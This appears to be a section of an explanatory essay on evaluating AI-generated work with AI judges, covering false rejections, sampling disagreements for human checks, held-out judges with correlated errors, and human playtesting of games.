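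Even if an AI judge's error rates stay the same, its rejections can become less reliable as the work it judges improves. When GPT-5.2 judged Lean translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a further review found real errors in only 4 of the 54 translations it rejected. Nearly all the translations were right, so most of the rejections were false alarms. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, which could have made the review lenient, but Zhang and colleagues had first compared the reviewers' verdicts with people's on an earlier set.

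A developer can save time by having people check mostly the cases where a panel of AI judges disagrees, but some unanimous cases need checking too. On Kohli's sentence pairs, the majority was wrong on about 251 of 681 disputed pairs and 29 of 319 unanimous ones. People could check one in five disputed cases and one in twenty unanimous ones, then estimate the total number of errors by counting each error in a disputed case as five and each one in a unanimous case as twenty.

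### Keep a judge and some players in reserve

A judge whose scores guided the generator is a poor choice for the final evaluation, because selection favours work that the judge overrates. For a similar reason, Kumar and colleagues scored their revisions with programs. If one judge had given the feedback and another had scored the result, any errors the judges shared would have looked like improvements.

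When no program can score the work, evaluators usually use a held-out judge instead. But Afrin and Shihab note that withholding a judge's scores doesn't make its errors independent. They compared two held-out judges from different model families, and the rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, work that one judge preferred tended to score worse with the other, and it was impossible to tell from the scores alone which judge was right.

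A held-out judge also loses its value if a studio uses it to choose which of 20 versions of a game to release, because it may have overrated the winner. The studio then needs fresh evidence, preferably from people.

A studio testing for enjoyment wants to know how people react, so no checker or panel can replace them. Maniar and Banatt can make their agent avoid combat or seek out fights by describing a personality to it, which changes the routes it takes and the quests it completes. They suggest this could reveal parts of a game that offer too little to one kind of player, but they don't claim the agent behaves like a person. At $0.69 a run, a studio could try dozens of personalities, then ask people to play the parts that seem to offer too little.

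A few players can catch a serious mistake, but small differences are harder to detect. If 60 of 100 people prefer the new version of a level, the 95% interval for the share who prefer it is 50% to 69%, which barely rules out a tie. They also need to play both versions, since a level that sounds fun may not be fun to play.

*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) suggests that mathematicians who no longer have to check each line can spend that time judging whether a result is significant. Studios could divide the work in a similar way, using programs to look for doors that won't open and asking players whether they want another level.
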